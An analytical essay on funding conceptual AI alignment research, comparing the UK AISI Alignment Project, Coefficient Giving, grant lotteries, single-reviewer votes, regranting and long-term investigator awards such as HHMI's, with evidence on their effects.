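UK AISI rejected about 700 applications at the first stage and 41 at the second. AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* allowed first-stage applicants up to 500 words for the problem and proposed solution, 500 for deliverables and a timeline, and 200 for the budget. The published timetable left one week between the deadline and the results, and rejected applicants got no individual feedback. Shortlisted applicants then had several weeks to improve their proposals with an AISI researcher who did not sit on the final panel. Conceptual proposals probably benefit most from these discussions, because a reviewer's objection may rest on a misunderstanding,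 but applicants get them only if their 500-word description of the problem and solution has already persuaded someone.

AISI judged applications on five criteria, and they do not all treat conceptual work alike.

| Criterion | What applicants have to show | Likely effect on a conceptual proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | A well-defined problem that fits the fund's aims | Mixed, because defining the problem may be the project |
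| Feasibility | Clear objectives, methods and expected outcomes | Hurts, because the researcher often can't say what the answer will look like |
| Innovation | Originality beyond incremental improvement | Helps |
| Actionability | Tangible outputs and a route to practical use | Hurts, unless reviewers count changing other researchers' plans |
| Team | Relevant expertise and a record of delivery | Helps established academics and hurts newcomers |

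UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) adds that an application must pass all five criteria, so excellence on innovation can't make up for a weakness elsewhere. Suppose an experimental proposal has a 90% chance of passing each criterion, and a conceptual one has the same chance on three of them but only a 50% chance on each of feasibility and actionability. If the judgements are independent, the experimental proposal passes all five 59% of the time and the conceptual one 18%.

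A funder could choose criteria that suit conceptual work better. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Assessment Criteria*, for example, include neglectedness, which is judged by how likely very similar work is to happen soon without the grant. AISI's five criteria have no equivalent. A company is unlikely to pay for a better definition of agency, so a theorist proposing one would score well on neglectedness.

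AISI told applicants that it had no preference between theoretical and empirical studies, and it accepts a research paper as a deliverable. The payment terms are more of an obstacle to theoretical work. AISI normally pays monthly in arrears, once grantees have reported on their milestones, and checks at the end whether they have achieved all the agreed outcomes. If grantees can't complete the project and have no valid reason, the funders may stop paying or ask for part of the money back. Projects should last six to 24 months, whereas Capecchi needed four years and a funder that didn't monitor him very closely.

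Public funders have to account for their spending, so they can't simply drop milestones, but they can agree on ones that reward an honest attempt. A milestone like "a definition of agency by month 12" gives the researcher a reason to claim success even if the definition doesn't work. A better milestone is "three candidate definitions and the best counterexample to each", which the researcher can deliver even if all three definitions fail, and a reviewer can judge whether the counterexamples are any good.

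### How much theory it bought

Theory is prominent in AISI's list of priorities. The list, as reproduced in Research Connect's *AISI Alignment Project*, starts with mathematical fields such as information theory and moves towards experimental work such as benchmark design. Two of the fund's expert advisers, the computer scientists Andrea Lincoln and Shafi Goldwasser, praise the fund for seeking provable guarantees. Most of the theory the fund asked for is therefore mathematical. A philosopher who wanted to study what such guarantees should cover could still apply, since AISI welcomed questions outside the list, but would have had to explain where the project fitted.

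AISI's announcement says that the 60 projects span fields such as mathematics, learning theory, economics and cognitive science. It doesn't divide them into theory and experiment, and it describes only three:

- The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris, with colleagues, are using the mathematics of incentives and information to study how to design rules for AI systems, including what a system should remember or forget.
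- LawZero, a non-profit founded by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them.
- Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are testing a training method whose results should follow a known probability distribution, which might make it easier to steer a model towards safe behaviour.

The ELLIS Institute in Tübingen (2026) describes another grant, which will pay five researchers for two years to study whether models can detect when they are being tested.

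Of these four, the economics project is the closest to conceptual research, because its value depends on whether the models capture what matters about AI. The others build or test something. AISI chose its three examples to show the range of the portfolio, so they are poor evidence of how much of each kind of work it contains. But they show that the fund paid for some theory and for work far from standard machine learning.

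One of the fund's aims was to attract people from other fields, which is usually expensive. In *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), Kyle Myers used NIH calls for research on particular topics to estimate how much money it takes to change a scientist's direction. Even a small change took a substantial amount of money in expectation, because scientists strongly preferred calls close to their existing work. Myers also found that targeted calls drew more productive scientists, which may more than offset the extra cost.

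AISI wrote its priorities as separate questions for each discipline so that applicants could stay closer to their own fields. An economist, for example, could apply as an economist. But researchers may add the word "alignment" to projects they were going to do anyway. Silverstein, for instance, had already helped to develop the training method that the grant will test, though testing whether it makes models safer is a real addition. This approach is also limited for conceptual work, because questions that belong to no existing discipline have no ready supply of applicants.

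The fund's future is uncertain. When the UK government announced the grants on 20 February 2026, it said there would be a second round, which AISI expected to open in the summer. But UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* now lists applications as closed and says that AISI is "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", although it expects to run other academic grant programmes. The same page says that the first round awarded more than £27 million, which would average about £450,000 a project. The February announcement gave £27 million as the total available, so the true average may be lower. Grantees whose projects end in 2027 have no promise of a renewal competition, which makes it harder to start work that needs four years.

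### Coefficient Giving's 2025 call

Coefficient Giving ran its own call for technical safety research in early 2025. It planned to spend roughly $40 million over five months across 21 research areas, and initially asked applicants for only 300 words. Most of the areas were experimental, but the list also included the theory of which solutions training tends to favour, conceptual clarity about the risks from powerful AI, and "moonshots" for aligning superintelligence. A conceptual researcher could therefore apply without presenting the work as cryptography or economics. The available grant data are too unreliable to show how much of the money went to such projects.

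The call closed on its original deadline, 15 April 2025. Open calls also take a lot of staff time, and Muehlhauser explained that Coefficient closed one for this reason.

Closing a call saves staff a lot of reading. If 800 people filled in the Alignment Project's first form to the limit, they would submit 960,000 words, and most of them would get no funding. Muehlhauser expected a new grantmaker to award about $600,000 a week, and at that pace a few weeks of reading could delay millions of dollars in grants. But closing a call also shuts out theorists whom the staff don't already know.

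## Lotteries, single-reviewer votes and the discretion of grantmakers

A theorist unknown to grantmakers usually has to win over a panel, and panels that average their scores tend to turn down proposals that reviewers disagree about. Funders have tried three ways to avoid this. Some draw lots among the proposals that reviewers consider good enough. Others give each reviewer a "golden ticket", a single vote that can secure funding for one proposal whatever the rest of the panel thinks. A few agencies let a programme manager decide alone and treat the reviews as advice.

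Near the funding line, the fine distinctions that reviewers draw between proposals may reflect taste or luck more than quality. A lottery protects unusual proposals from those distinctions, though it adds no information about which proposals are best. A golden ticket lets one reviewer get a proposal funded, because that reviewer may know something that the average score does not reflect. A programme manager can also use knowledge that no reviewer has, such as which approaches the other grants already cover.

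### Drawing lots above a quality bar

New Zealand's Health Research Council has used a lottery to award its Explorer Grants since 2013, and was the first government funder to do so. *The acceptability of using a lottery to allocate research funding* (Liu et al., 2020) found that only a quarter of surveyed applicants thought a lottery inappropriate for these grants, which are small and go to risky projects. Support was higher among applicants who had won funding.

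The Volkswagen Foundation, a private German funder, combined a lottery with a jury in its Experiment! scheme. *To fund or not to fund?* describes how the jury read anonymous proposals, rejected the weak ones and chose its favourites from the rest. The other good proposals went into a draw. *Funding mechanisms as incentive systems* (2026) reports that the scheme's grantees became more diverse, and that the lottery's winners did as well as the jury's favourites on standard measures such as publications and patent applications. The jury's final choice apparently added little by those measures, but publication counts are a poor way to judge a scheme meant to fund daring ideas.

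The most detailed evidence comes from the Austrian Science Fund's 1000 Ideas programme, which since 2019 has offered €50,000 to €175,000 for up to two years of high-risk research. The fund's scientific board screens anonymous applications for plausibility, an international jury decides which are good enough, and the final choice is partly random. Vingre's *Funding high-risk research* describes an evaluation by the consultancy Technopolis, which compared the programme with the fund's ordinary grants. Applicants' past citations mattered less in 1000 Ideas, and signs of interdisciplinary or novel work in their publications mattered more. Citation counts for the funded projects also varied more. About a quarter of grantees said they had missed their original aims, but most had no trouble publishing.

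It is hard to tell how much of this the lottery caused. A draw can help novel researchers only by stopping reviewers from marking them down. Anonymity would also make past citations matter less, and an open invitation to fail would attract bolder projects even if a jury made every decision. The fund (FWF) accepts that the programme works best as a separate scheme with small budgets and short terms. Those conditions would suit a first attempt at a conceptual question better than the years of work that might follow.

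Lotteries also attract applicants. The British Academy, which supports the humanities and social sciences, began drawing lots for its small research grants in 2022. About 60% of applicants pass the initial quality check and enter the draw. Applications rose from about 600 a round to more than 1,100, which cuts each applicant's chance of a grant by almost half if the number of grants stays the same.

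For conceptual alignment proposals, the quality check may be the main obstacle. A lottery among the proposals shortlisted by the UK's Alignment Project would have given each a 59% chance of a grant, but it would not have helped the large majority rejected at the first stage.

Drawing lots would also help a funder find out what its money achieves, because winners and losers would otherwise differ only by chance. But one funder's lottery would include too few people to show this reliably. If 40% of funded theorists produced something valuable, compared with 20% of those who lost the draw, a standard statistical test with 30 people in each group would miss the difference more often than not. Several funders would have to pool their results, and somebody would still have to judge what counts as valuable.

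### One reviewer's vote

The Villum Foundation in Denmark argues that consensus panels may exclude breakthrough ideas that at first seem unripe, too risky or even naive. Since 2017, its Villum Experiment programme has given each reviewer one "decisive vote" per round. Reviewers don't know who the applicants are. They also don't deliberate, according to Madsen, Mongeon and Schneider's *Gender Disparity in Funding Rates in Double-Blind Grant Peer Review* (2025). The foundation ranks the proposals by score, takes the decisive votes into account and then checks the leading applicants' CVs. The votes accounted for 31% of the grants in one round, according to *What works for peer review and decision-making in research funding* (2022).

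The US National Science Foundation may follow. Its technology directorate described a golden ticket in 2023, and its budget request for the 2027 financial year proposes trials across the agency. The foundation also announced an Office of Metascience (the study of how science works) in September 2026. Wang (2026) reports these details in *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* and found no evaluation of outcomes attached to the proposal.

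The Villum programme does not yet offer a comparison between one reviewer's favourites and what the panel would have chosen instead. *Risk-taking and research funding* (Bloch et al., 2026) used interviews and surveys to study how its grantees perceived risk. Their answers can show whether they felt freer to try something uncertain, but not whether the reviewer's favourites turned out better.

Wang tried to fill the gap with data from the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a machine-learning conference that publishes reviewers' scores even for papers it rejects. The main analysis covers 10,625 papers that the conference rejected between 2017 and 2024, excluding 2020. Wang supposed that the conference had extra places equal to 10% of the papers it accepted each year, and filled them using different rules. One rule imitated a golden ticket by picking the papers with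 the largest difference between their highest and second-highest scores, after adjusting for the panel's average and the number of reviewers. Wang then compared the papers' citation percentiles among that year's submissions, counting citations over two years.

| Rule for choosing among rejected papers | Average citation percentile, compared with a lottery | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Highest panel average | 6.63 points higher | 4.11 to 8.66 |
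| Highest single score | 5.61 points higher | 3.59 to 8.47 |
| Most disagreement in either direction | 1.91 points higher | −0.26 to 4.29 |
| Strongest lone support | 1.12 points lower | −3.58 to 1.02 |

The panel average beat lone support by 7.75 points (interval 4.35 to 11.09). Lone support did about as well as a lottery, with any difference probably under five points. However, Wang chose the five-point margin after seeing preliminary results, and the equivalence didn't hold when the extra places were only 5% of the accepted papers. A separate comparison used 698 pairs of papers. Both papers in a pair had the same panel average, but only one had a reviewer who scored it above the usual bar for acceptance. The difference in citations was close to zero.

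One would expect this if reviewers were equally well informed. Suppose each score is the paper's true quality plus an independent error, and the errors follow the same bell curve for every reviewer. The average then contains all the information the scores give about quality, and a lone high score is just a large error. But if one of four reviewers is an expert whose errors have a variance of 1, and the other three reviewers' errors have a variance of 9, the best estimate gives the expert's score 75% of the weight instead of 25%.

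Scores alone don't show which reviewer is the expert, but a reviewer with a single ticket may well save it for a proposal they understand unusually well. This matters for conceptual alignment research, where perhaps one member of a panel has followed a line of argument for years and the rest are new to it. Wang couldn't test whether reviewers would use a single ticket this way, because ICLR's reviewers are anonymous and can give more than one high score.

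Citations to machine-learning papers are also a doubtful guide to conceptual proposals. ICLR's reviewers read finished papers, but reviewers of proposals have to guess what the applicant will find. Highly novel papers also tend to overtake ordinary ones in citations only from the fourth year, and Wang's longest window was three years. Averaging percentiles also hides the rare successes that golden tickets are meant to fund. Suppose one rule picks ten papers that all reach the 60th percentile, while another picks nine at the 50th and one that becomes the most cited of its year. The second rule scores lower, with an average of about 55, even if its top paper transforms the field.

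Wang acknowledges most of these limits and recommends the panel average only as a benchmark for judging real tickets, which seems right. A funder with money for a few more grants can go further down its existing list, and evidence from actual grants suggests this works reasonably well. When the Recovery Act of 2009 gave the NIH's heart and lung institute extra money, the institute funded 165 grants below its usual line. Wang cites a 2015 comparison in which these had about the same citation impact per million dollars as 458 grants above the line. Golden tickets should at least do better than funding further down the list, but for conceptual work a funder would need to judge the results by something other than two years of citations.

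### A manager who decides alone

At ARPA-E, a US government agency for energy technology, programme directors choose what to fund but also collect outside reviews of every full proposal. *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2024) uses these reviews to compare the directors' choices with those that a ranking by review score would have produced. It covers 1,216 proposals from 2009 to 2015, most with two to four reviews.

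Among 165 completed projects, 55% had average scores too low to win funding under a strict ranking. Reviewers' scores still influenced the directors, since choosing without regard to scores would have pushed the figure towards 69%. An extra point on the five-point scale was associated with a 19-percentage-point rise in the chance of funding, compared with 47 under a strict ranking by average. Directors were also more likely to choose proposals that at least one reviewer rated highly, and low ratings from others made little difference. Between two proposals with the same average score, directors tended to prefer the one that more reviewers called "creative".

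Projects that directors funded despite low scores did about as well as the others at producing publications, patent applications and commercial interest. This supports discretion less than it appears to, because the estimate is compatible with these projects being anywhere from 20 percentage points less likely to 9 points more likely to publish at least one paper. The data also can't show what the high-scoring proposals that directors turned down would have achieved. Kearney also invests with a firm that supports some companies funded by ARPA-E, though the study states its limits openly.

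*Administrative discretion in scientific funding* (Ginther and Heggeness, 2020) was less favourable to discretion. It examined an NIH fellowship programme for postdoctoral researchers in which institute staff could depart from the reviewers' ranking. The reviewers' recommendations were better than the staff's choices at predicting who would later succeed as an independent researcher. The results may differ from ARPA-E's because NIH staff adjust a ranking at the margin, while an ARPA-E director designs the whole programme, can spread its money over different technical approaches, and then manages the projects. ARPA-E directors are technical experts who serve for about three years, so they have little career incentive to make safe choices.

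In a separate paper on agencies like ARPA-E, Azoulay and colleagues conclude that the model suits research with a clear mission on early-stage technologies. Alignment research has a clear mission, but ARPA-E's directors also have measurable targets. One programme sought electric-car batteries that cost no more than $250 per kilowatt-hour, when they typically cost $800 to $1,200. A director with eccentric taste would eventually learn whether the batteries met the target. Someone who picks conceptual projects by personal judgement may never find out so clearly whether they chose well.

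### Discretion in alignment funding

Alignment funders already rely heavily on individual judgement, most simply through regranting, in which a funder gives a chosen person a budget to award to others. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* lists 331 grants by 22 regrantors, worth $5.1 million in total. In the cycle from April 2025 to June 2026, the average grant was about $14,000. Because the grants are small, regrantors can risk one on somebody with an odd idea and no institutional affiliation.

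Some of that money went to conceptual work. Three regrantors gave $80,000 to research on "acausal" interactions, which concern how agents might coordinate without being able to affect one another. Another $40,000 went to a project on building world-models that are separate from the rest of an AI system. The largest recipient, at $365,000, was Forethought, a group that studies how society should handle the arrival of superintelligent AI. Regrantors don't just fund people who work the way they do. Neel Nanda, whose own research at Google DeepMind is firmly experimental, gave $200,000 of Forethought's total, and Richard Ngo, who favours mathematical theory, gave most of his money to Apart Research, praising its "culture of hands-on experimentation".

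The Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose money comes mainly from the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, pools several people's judgements without averaging them. In outline, its "S-process" (short for "simulation process") begins with a group of recommenders reading the applications. Each recommender sets out where their first dollars should go, then the next, and so on over a wide range of budgets. Software simulates the grants that would follow from any division of money between recommenders. The funders make their decisions last, after seeing the reasoning and the likely results.

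Suppose recommender A would give the first $100,000 to a theory group and the next $100,000 to a testing lab, while B would give the first $100,000 to the lab and nothing to the theorists. If the funders allocate $100,000 according to each recommender's preferences, both organizations get $100,000. Under an average score, B's indifference could have left the theory group without funding. The process therefore works somewhat like a golden ticket, except that the funders decide how much each person's ticket is worth. But with a larger budget, A might leave the lab off the list in the hope that B will pay for it, so the funders have to read the explanations closely enough to notice.

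The main round takes place only once a year. Between rounds, designated individuals can make quick "speculation grants", and an applicant needs one to enter the main round. So a theorist has to convince just one person at the first stage.

At Coefficient Giving, a staff member investigates a proposal and writes a recommendation for more senior people to approve. JulianHazell (2026), who worked there for two and a half years, writes in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* that the investigator can also reshape the proposal by suggesting a larger budget, a different plan or a new hire. The senior staff may know little about the subject, so much of the job is explaining why a grant deserves their support. A conceptual proposal therefore has to remain convincing when the investigator summarizes it for them.

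### Too few people to spend the money

JulianHazell estimates, with low confidence, that 30 to 60 people in the world investigate and recommend AI safety grants full time. If they direct $1 billion a year, each is responsible for $17 million to $33 million. At Coefficient, JulianHazell regularly saw promising proposals wait too long or fail because nobody had time to evaluate them.

Some people doubt that more grantmakers would help. In the discussion of lukeprog's post on the shortage, Marcus Abramovitch, a Manifund regrantor, estimated that there were only about 28 people working on AI safety for each grantmaker, many of them at companies that need no grants. A Coefficient grantmaker replied that his estimate of the workforce was too low, and that the relevant number was how many people could work in the field if somebody funded them. The reply is fair, but it makes the shortage hard to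 measure, since almost anyone might count as a potential recruit.

Another commenter, Buhl, asked why Coefficient didn't lower its standard of investigation instead of hiring. If a month's investigation produces one grant worth 1.2 and a week's produces one worth 1, the quick method yields 4 a month and the careful one 1.2. The quick method is far better when money is sitting idle, but the careful one gets more from each grant, which matters when money is scarce. JulianHazell answered that funders were already investigating less rigorously than a year earlier.

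The shortage affects small grants most. Investigating a theorist's request for $50,000 may take as long as investigating an organization's request for $5 million, so a busy grantmaker has good reason to put the theorist off. Regranting partly solves this by letting people with other jobs make the small decisions.

Coefficient, by contrast, has put more of its staff time into finding founders. In this approach, which grantmakers call active grantmaking, staff sketch a project themselves and help a founder start it. Passive grantmaking means evaluating the proposals that arrive. Muehlhauser says that much of Coefficient's success with active grantmaking has come from people outside its immediate networks who went on to build large new organizations, and that it takes far more staff time per dollar than answering applications.

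The method suits gaps that a grantmaker can describe in advance, such as a shortage of auditors for AI companies. It suits conceptual research less well, because the most valuable contribution may be a question nobody has thought to ask. Some funders separate ideas from the people who carry them out. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, pays $10,000 for project proposals it publishes and then helps find someone to lead them. But a conceptual proposal is hard to hand over like this, because describing the problem clearly enough for a stranger to take it on may be the hardest part of the work.

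An active grantmaker could still search for theorists instead of founders, by reading obscure forum posts and asking the authors what they would do with two years' salary. JulianHazell warns that grantmaking favours breadth and seldom allows months on one question. A funder who wanted such a search would probably have to hire a researcher to do it and keep other work from taking up their time.

### Favouritism, shared opinions and few donors

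People who give away money at their own discretion can favour their friends or people like themselves. Some NIH institutes fund applications out of rank order. *Racial inequity in grant funding from the US National Institutes of Health* reports that in one sample, about 119 applications from white scientists won funding despite scores in the 35th to 59th percentile range, while none from Black scientists did. This is a reason for concern, but not a reliable measure of bias. Black scientists submit only about 1.5% of applications, so equal treatment might have produced just two or three such awards.

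The usual safeguard is a written explanation. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Selected NIH Institutes Met Requirements to Document Peer Review* recommended that the NIH update its guidance on justifying grants made out of order. Manifund's regrantors often publish their reasons and conflicts of interest. One who gave $50,000 to Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the Alignment Forum, disclosed that their employer was working with Lightcone. Disclosure lets outsiders object. A rule against funding acquaintances would exclude many of the people who understand the work, because the field is so small. Anonymous applications are no better, because a specialist will often recognize an author from the argument.

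Shared opinions are harder to disclose. Five of the 14 regrantors who made grants in Manifund's latest cycle backed Forethought. They may have reached the same view independently or heard the same praise from the same people. If five judges' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average of their judgments is only about as reliable as the average from 1.7 independent judges. Recruiting people from similar backgrounds can make this worse. A commenter on Muehlhauser's post pointed out that the recent graduates he had named as successful hires had all gone to Harvard or Oxford.

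A funder can ask reviewers to record their views before discussing them, as Villum does by having them work separately. It can also choose judges who disagree about what alignment needs and give each a budget to spend without seeking agreement. If ten such judges each independently have a 30% chance of supporting an unusual proposal, there is a 97% chance that at least one will support it. If they all think alike, the chance stays at 30%. Bad proposals are also more likely to be funded this way. A bad conceptual project usually wastes a salary, which a well-funded field can afford, but research that might make AI more capable calls for more caution.

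None of this removes the dependence on a few donors. By Manifund's figures, Coefficient accounts for more than half of the philanthropic money expected in 2026, and its $160 million grant to Resolution alone is about 30 times the total that Manifund's regrantors have ever awarded. Having ten regrantors with different opinions offers little protection if one person funds all of them and can stop at any time.

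A large funder's silence can also mislead smaller ones. Muehlhauser explained that Coefficient may leave a good organization short of money because it funded the group recently and can't reassess it every few months, or because the group is waiting in a queue. To an outside donor, this can look the same as a rejection on the merits. Another commenter, Larks, suggested that Coefficient could easily remedy this by telling the Survival and Flourishing Fund which of these reasons applied to each applicant.

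## Long-term awards to individual researchers

With an investigator award, the funder backs a person and judges the results late, so the proposal matters much less than it does with lotteries and golden tickets, which change how a funder chooses between proposals. Capecchi's loosely supervised NIH grant worked this way by accident, but the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a large American non-profit that funds biomedical research, does it deliberately. A study of its investigators is the best-known evidence in the debate over whether to fund people or projects.

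### The Howard Hughes award

At the time of Azoulay and colleagues' study, HHMI appointed investigators for five years (since lengthened to seven) and let them change topics without asking permission. The first review was lenient. Investigators submitted only five papers for renewal, so a long list of minor publications did not help them. Those who lost the award got two more years of support while winding down. A standard NIH grant lasted three to five years, had more specific aims, and ended at once if the NIH did not renew it.

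These terms closely match the contract that encouraged exploration in the model by Manso, one of the study's co-authors. "The researcher has to believe that short-term failure will not be punished," Azoulay told MIT News.

The study tracked the work of 73 scientists from their appointment by HHMI between 1993 and 1995 until 2006. It compared them with 393 scientists who had won early-career prizes and worked on NIH grants. Since HHMI appoints people who are already doing very well, a simple comparison would overstate the award's effect. Azoulay and colleagues therefore used each scientist's earlier record to estimate their chance of being appointed, and gave more weight to prize winners who resembled HHMI appointees. They then compared how much each group's output changed after the appointment date.

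HHMI investigators published 39% more papers than the comparison group, 96% more papers in the top 1% by citations, and 35% more papers that were cited less than anything they had published before. The keywords on their papers were newer and differed more from those in their earlier work.

The rise in flops, often cited as evidence of risk-taking, is weaker evidence than it looks, because the investigators had more flops mostly as a result of publishing more. Suppose a scientist would otherwise have published 50 papers, with five in the top 1% and ten flops. Applying the three percentages gives about 70 papers, with ten in the top 1% and 13 or 14 flops. The share of top papers rises from 10% to 14%, while the share of flops stays at about a fifth. The keywords are better evidence that the investigators explored, and the higher share of top papers suggests that the exploration succeeded.

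### What else could explain the gap

HHMI's panels may simply have been good at spotting people who were about to do their best work. Weighting can adjust only for what is in the records, and a panel may know about a promising idea before anyone publishes it.

Suppose, as a rough illustration with invented numbers, that among equally accomplished scientists, a quarter will each produce four top papers over the next decade and the rest will each produce one. Scientists chosen at random would average 1.75 top papers. If half of the panel's choices came from the productive quarter, they would average 2.5, or 43% more, even if the award had no effect. A gap of 96% would require about four-fifths of the choices to come from that quarter. On these numbers, selection could easily explain part of the gap, but it could explain all of it only if the panels were remarkably good at identifying productive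 scientists.

The estimate also depends on the comparison group. In the 2009 draft, HHMI investigators had three times as many top-1% papers as the prize winners (roughly twice as many in the published version), but 50% more than 92 holders of MERIT awards, which the NIH gives to especially promising projects and which can run for up to ten years. The investigators and MERIT holders had about the same number of papers in the top 5%. Long funding could explain the smaller gap, but the MERIT holders may also have been better scientists than the prize winners.

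Money is another possible explanation. If the award doubled a laboratory's budget, a 96% increase in top papers would mean that it produced no more of them per dollar than ordinary grants do. A famous award also attracts good students and postdocs, who do much of the work in a biology laboratory. According to the draft, HHMI investigators had trained an average of 1.13 early-career prize winners, compared with 0.24 for the NIH group.

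Prestige could raise citations even if the work were no better. *Matthew: Effect or Fable?* (Azoulay, Stuart and Wang, 2014) tested this by tracking citations to papers that investigators had published before HHMI appointed them. Those citations rose only slightly and briefly after the appointment, so prestige probably explains little of the main result. But the boost was larger when a paper's quality was uncertain, as it usually is in conceptual alignment research. A prestigious alignment award might therefore make its winners' arguments more influential without making them better.

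Even if the award did cause the improvement, nobody knows which part of it mattered. Stephan and Franzoni (2023, *Encouraging high-risk high-reward research at NIH*) note that the results might come from how HHMI selects people, the longer term, or its not demanding early results. Azoulay has also said it is unclear how well the model would scale. The blog Nintil emphasizes this doubt because HHMI funds a narrow elite, and calls the size of the effect "perhaps too good to be true".

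Whether a similar award would help conceptual researchers as much depends on why HHMI's investigators did better. If it was because they could buy equipment and hire excellent postdocs, the award would do much less for someone who mostly reads, thinks and argues. It might do just as much if the investigators did better because they could abandon a bad question without losing their income. NIH panels, by contrast, were less likely to renew the grants of people who changed direction.

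### Long grants without a lenient renewal

European Research Council (ERC) grants give some idea of the effect of large, long-term awards without HHMI's other terms. Since 2007 the ERC has given individual scientists up to five years of funding, averaging about €2 million, with the stated aim of supporting high-risk, high-gain research. But applicants still write a detailed proposal, and winners must compete again for further funding, so the award is closer to a generous project grant than to HHMI's awards.

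*Do Funding Agencies Select and Enable Risky Research* (Veugelers, Wang and Stephan, 2022) compared successful and unsuccessful applicants from 2007 to 2013. It used the novelty measure from *Bias against novelty in science* to check whether each applicant had published at least one highly novel paper in the five years before applying, and whether they published one in the five years after.

Winning made no significant difference to established scientists. Early-career winners became more likely to publish a highly novel paper than applicants who had reached the second stage and lost. But about three-fifths of this difference, on the scale of the statistical model, came from the losers becoming less likely to do so. Veugelers and colleagues cautiously suggest that the losers had learned that novel work goes unrewarded. If so, the grant helped the winners less than the comparison implies,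 and a competition that rejects nearly everyone might reduce the total amount of novel work. Alternatively, novelty may decline as careers advance, and the grant may have prevented this, in which case the whole difference is due to the grant.

The result is also fragile. It disappeared when the researchers counted papers in the top 5% for novelty instead of the top 1%, and when they used Uzzi and colleagues' measure of unusual journal pairs. It held in the physical sciences and engineering but not in the life sciences, where HHMI works.

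The ERC grants also had no significant effect on the chance of publishing a paper in the top 1% by citations. This seems to contradict the HHMI study, but the ERC study was less able to detect such an effect. It followed people for only five years after they applied, roughly the length of the grant, and measured only whether they had any top paper, so a scientist who went from two to four would show no change. Still, the contrast gives some reason to doubt that a long grant is enough without the freedom and the lenient review.

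### Security for junior researchers

Japan has long given professors block funding, money that comes through their institution without a competition between projects. Wang, Lee and Walsh, in *Funding model and creativity in science*, combined a survey of Japanese scientists with data on about 1,400 of their papers. They expected competitive grants to produce less novel work than block funding, but competitively funded papers were on average about 0.17 standard deviations more novel.

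Among senior researchers, competitively funded papers were about 0.3 standard deviations more novel than block-funded ones, but among junior researchers they were about 0.16 standard deviations less novel. Women also did comparatively better with block funding, but this estimate is imprecise because they led only 5% of the papers.

The cause is unclear. Senior researchers may have won competitive grants for their most unusual ideas, while junior researchers submitted their safest. Wang, Lee and Walsh tried to separate this selection effect from the effect of the funding by comparing projects that went as planned with projects that changed course. The disadvantage for junior researchers was larger when the project changed, which suggests that competitive funding may have restricted them after they won it. But they admit that this test rests on "perhaps heroic assumptions". Their definition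 of a competitively funded project was also loose, requiring only a quarter of the money to come from outside the institution.

The Japanese and European results both suggest that early-career researchers benefit most from security. In the survey reported in *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, however, longer hypothetical grants made only tenured researchers more willing to take risks. These findings may be compatible. A junior researcher with a five-year grant but no permanent job still has to impress a hiring committee before the grant ends. An ERC grant is prestigious enough to help with that, and a Japanese assistant professor with block funding already has a post. Independent alignment researchers often have neither a post nor such a prestigious grant.

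### The NIH's own version

The NIH has run a small scheme of this kind since 2004, the Pioneer Award, which pays $700,000 a year for five years, plus overheads. According to NJIT's *NIH Director's Pioneer Award (DP1 Clinical Trial Optional)*, the award emphasizes the investigator's qualities as well as the innovativeness of the research. Preliminary data are optional. The NIH makes about seven awards a year, to roughly 5% of applicants. Stephan and Franzoni report concern that such low odds discourage people from applying.

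*An Outcome Evaluation of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Director's Pioneer Award Programme* (Wilson, Jonas and colleagues) used citations and expert reviews to assess the first three groups of winners. They did as well as or better than both similar scientists on ordinary NIH grants and finalists who had missed out. The finalists are the more useful comparison because they had passed most of the same selection. But the winners' advantage could be very small, and the comparison involves only a few dozen of them. The judges also presumably chose the people they thought best, so some advantage would appear even if the money had no effect.

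Stephan and Franzoni see no clear evidence that the NIH's high-risk schemes lead to riskier research. They suspect the schemes don't, partly because the schemes make up such a small fraction of the agency's funding. A scientist who holds a Pioneer Award for five years still expects to spend the rest of their career applying for ordinary grants. The NIH continues to fund the schemes. The Cancer Letter's *NIH awards $237.5M to advance biomedical and behavioral research* (2026) reported 58 new awards in October across the agency's high-risk programme, or about $4.1 million each.

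### What alignment researchers get

Few alignment researchers have anything like an HHMI appointment. Many independent researchers live on small personal grants, and most of the better-funded alternatives require finishing a degree or satisfying a supervisor.

| Arrangement | Usual length | What happens at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Small personal grant | A few months to a year | The researcher applies again |
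| Training fellowship such as MATS | About three months | Some fellows get an extension of six months or more |
| Alignment Project grant | Six months to two years | No promise of a renewal competition |
| Postdoctoral fellowship | One to three years, often with yearly renewal | The researcher looks for another job |
| PhD fellowship | Up to five years | The student graduates |
| Tenured academic post | Indefinite | Salary continues, but staff and computing need grants |
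| HHMI award in the 1990s | Five years | Review of five papers, with a two-year phase-down for those who lose |

HHMI's phase-down period alone was as long as the Alignment Project's longest grants. The average regrant on Manifund, about $14,000, would cover a salary of $70,000 a year for less than two and a half months. The Corrigibility Research Fund's first grants averaged $16,500, which would cover the same salary for less than three months.

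Short grants also force researchers to show results before the grant ends. If a funder takes two months to decide, someone on a six-month grant has to reapply after four months, with whatever they have by then. The risk of losing funding compounds with each renewal. A researcher with an 80% chance of renewal every six months has only about a one-in-three chance of staying funded for three years, so it is sensible for them to keep a few publishable results in reserve.

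A series of small grants can add up to long-term support if the funder keeps believing in the researcher. The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants to reduce catastrophic risks, gave Wentworth $30,000 for a theory of abstraction. In 2021, with the theory still unfinished, the fund gave another $35,000 to develop tools for testing one of the theory's central hypotheses. But the researcher is not promised further grants in advance, and in Manso's model people explore because they have such a promise.

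Fellowships offer more security. In 2018, Coefficient Giving began supporting PhD students in AI for up to five years. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, has offered PhD fellowships of similar length for work on AI's existential risks, and postdoctoral fellowships of up to three years. These are long enough to work on a difficult question. However, a PhD student usually needs publications to get the next job, and a conceptual argument may not help much if no journal in the field has reviewers who know how to assess it. Academics working towards tenure have the same problem. Tenured academics who want to spend years on a question that may not produce results are better placed to do so than almost anyone else.

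Alignment funders could easily afford longer awards. Paying 50 people $150,000 a year for five years would cost $37.5 million, or about 2% of the philanthropic money expected in 2026 alone. The harder questions are whether five years is too long and whether anyone can identify the right 50 people.

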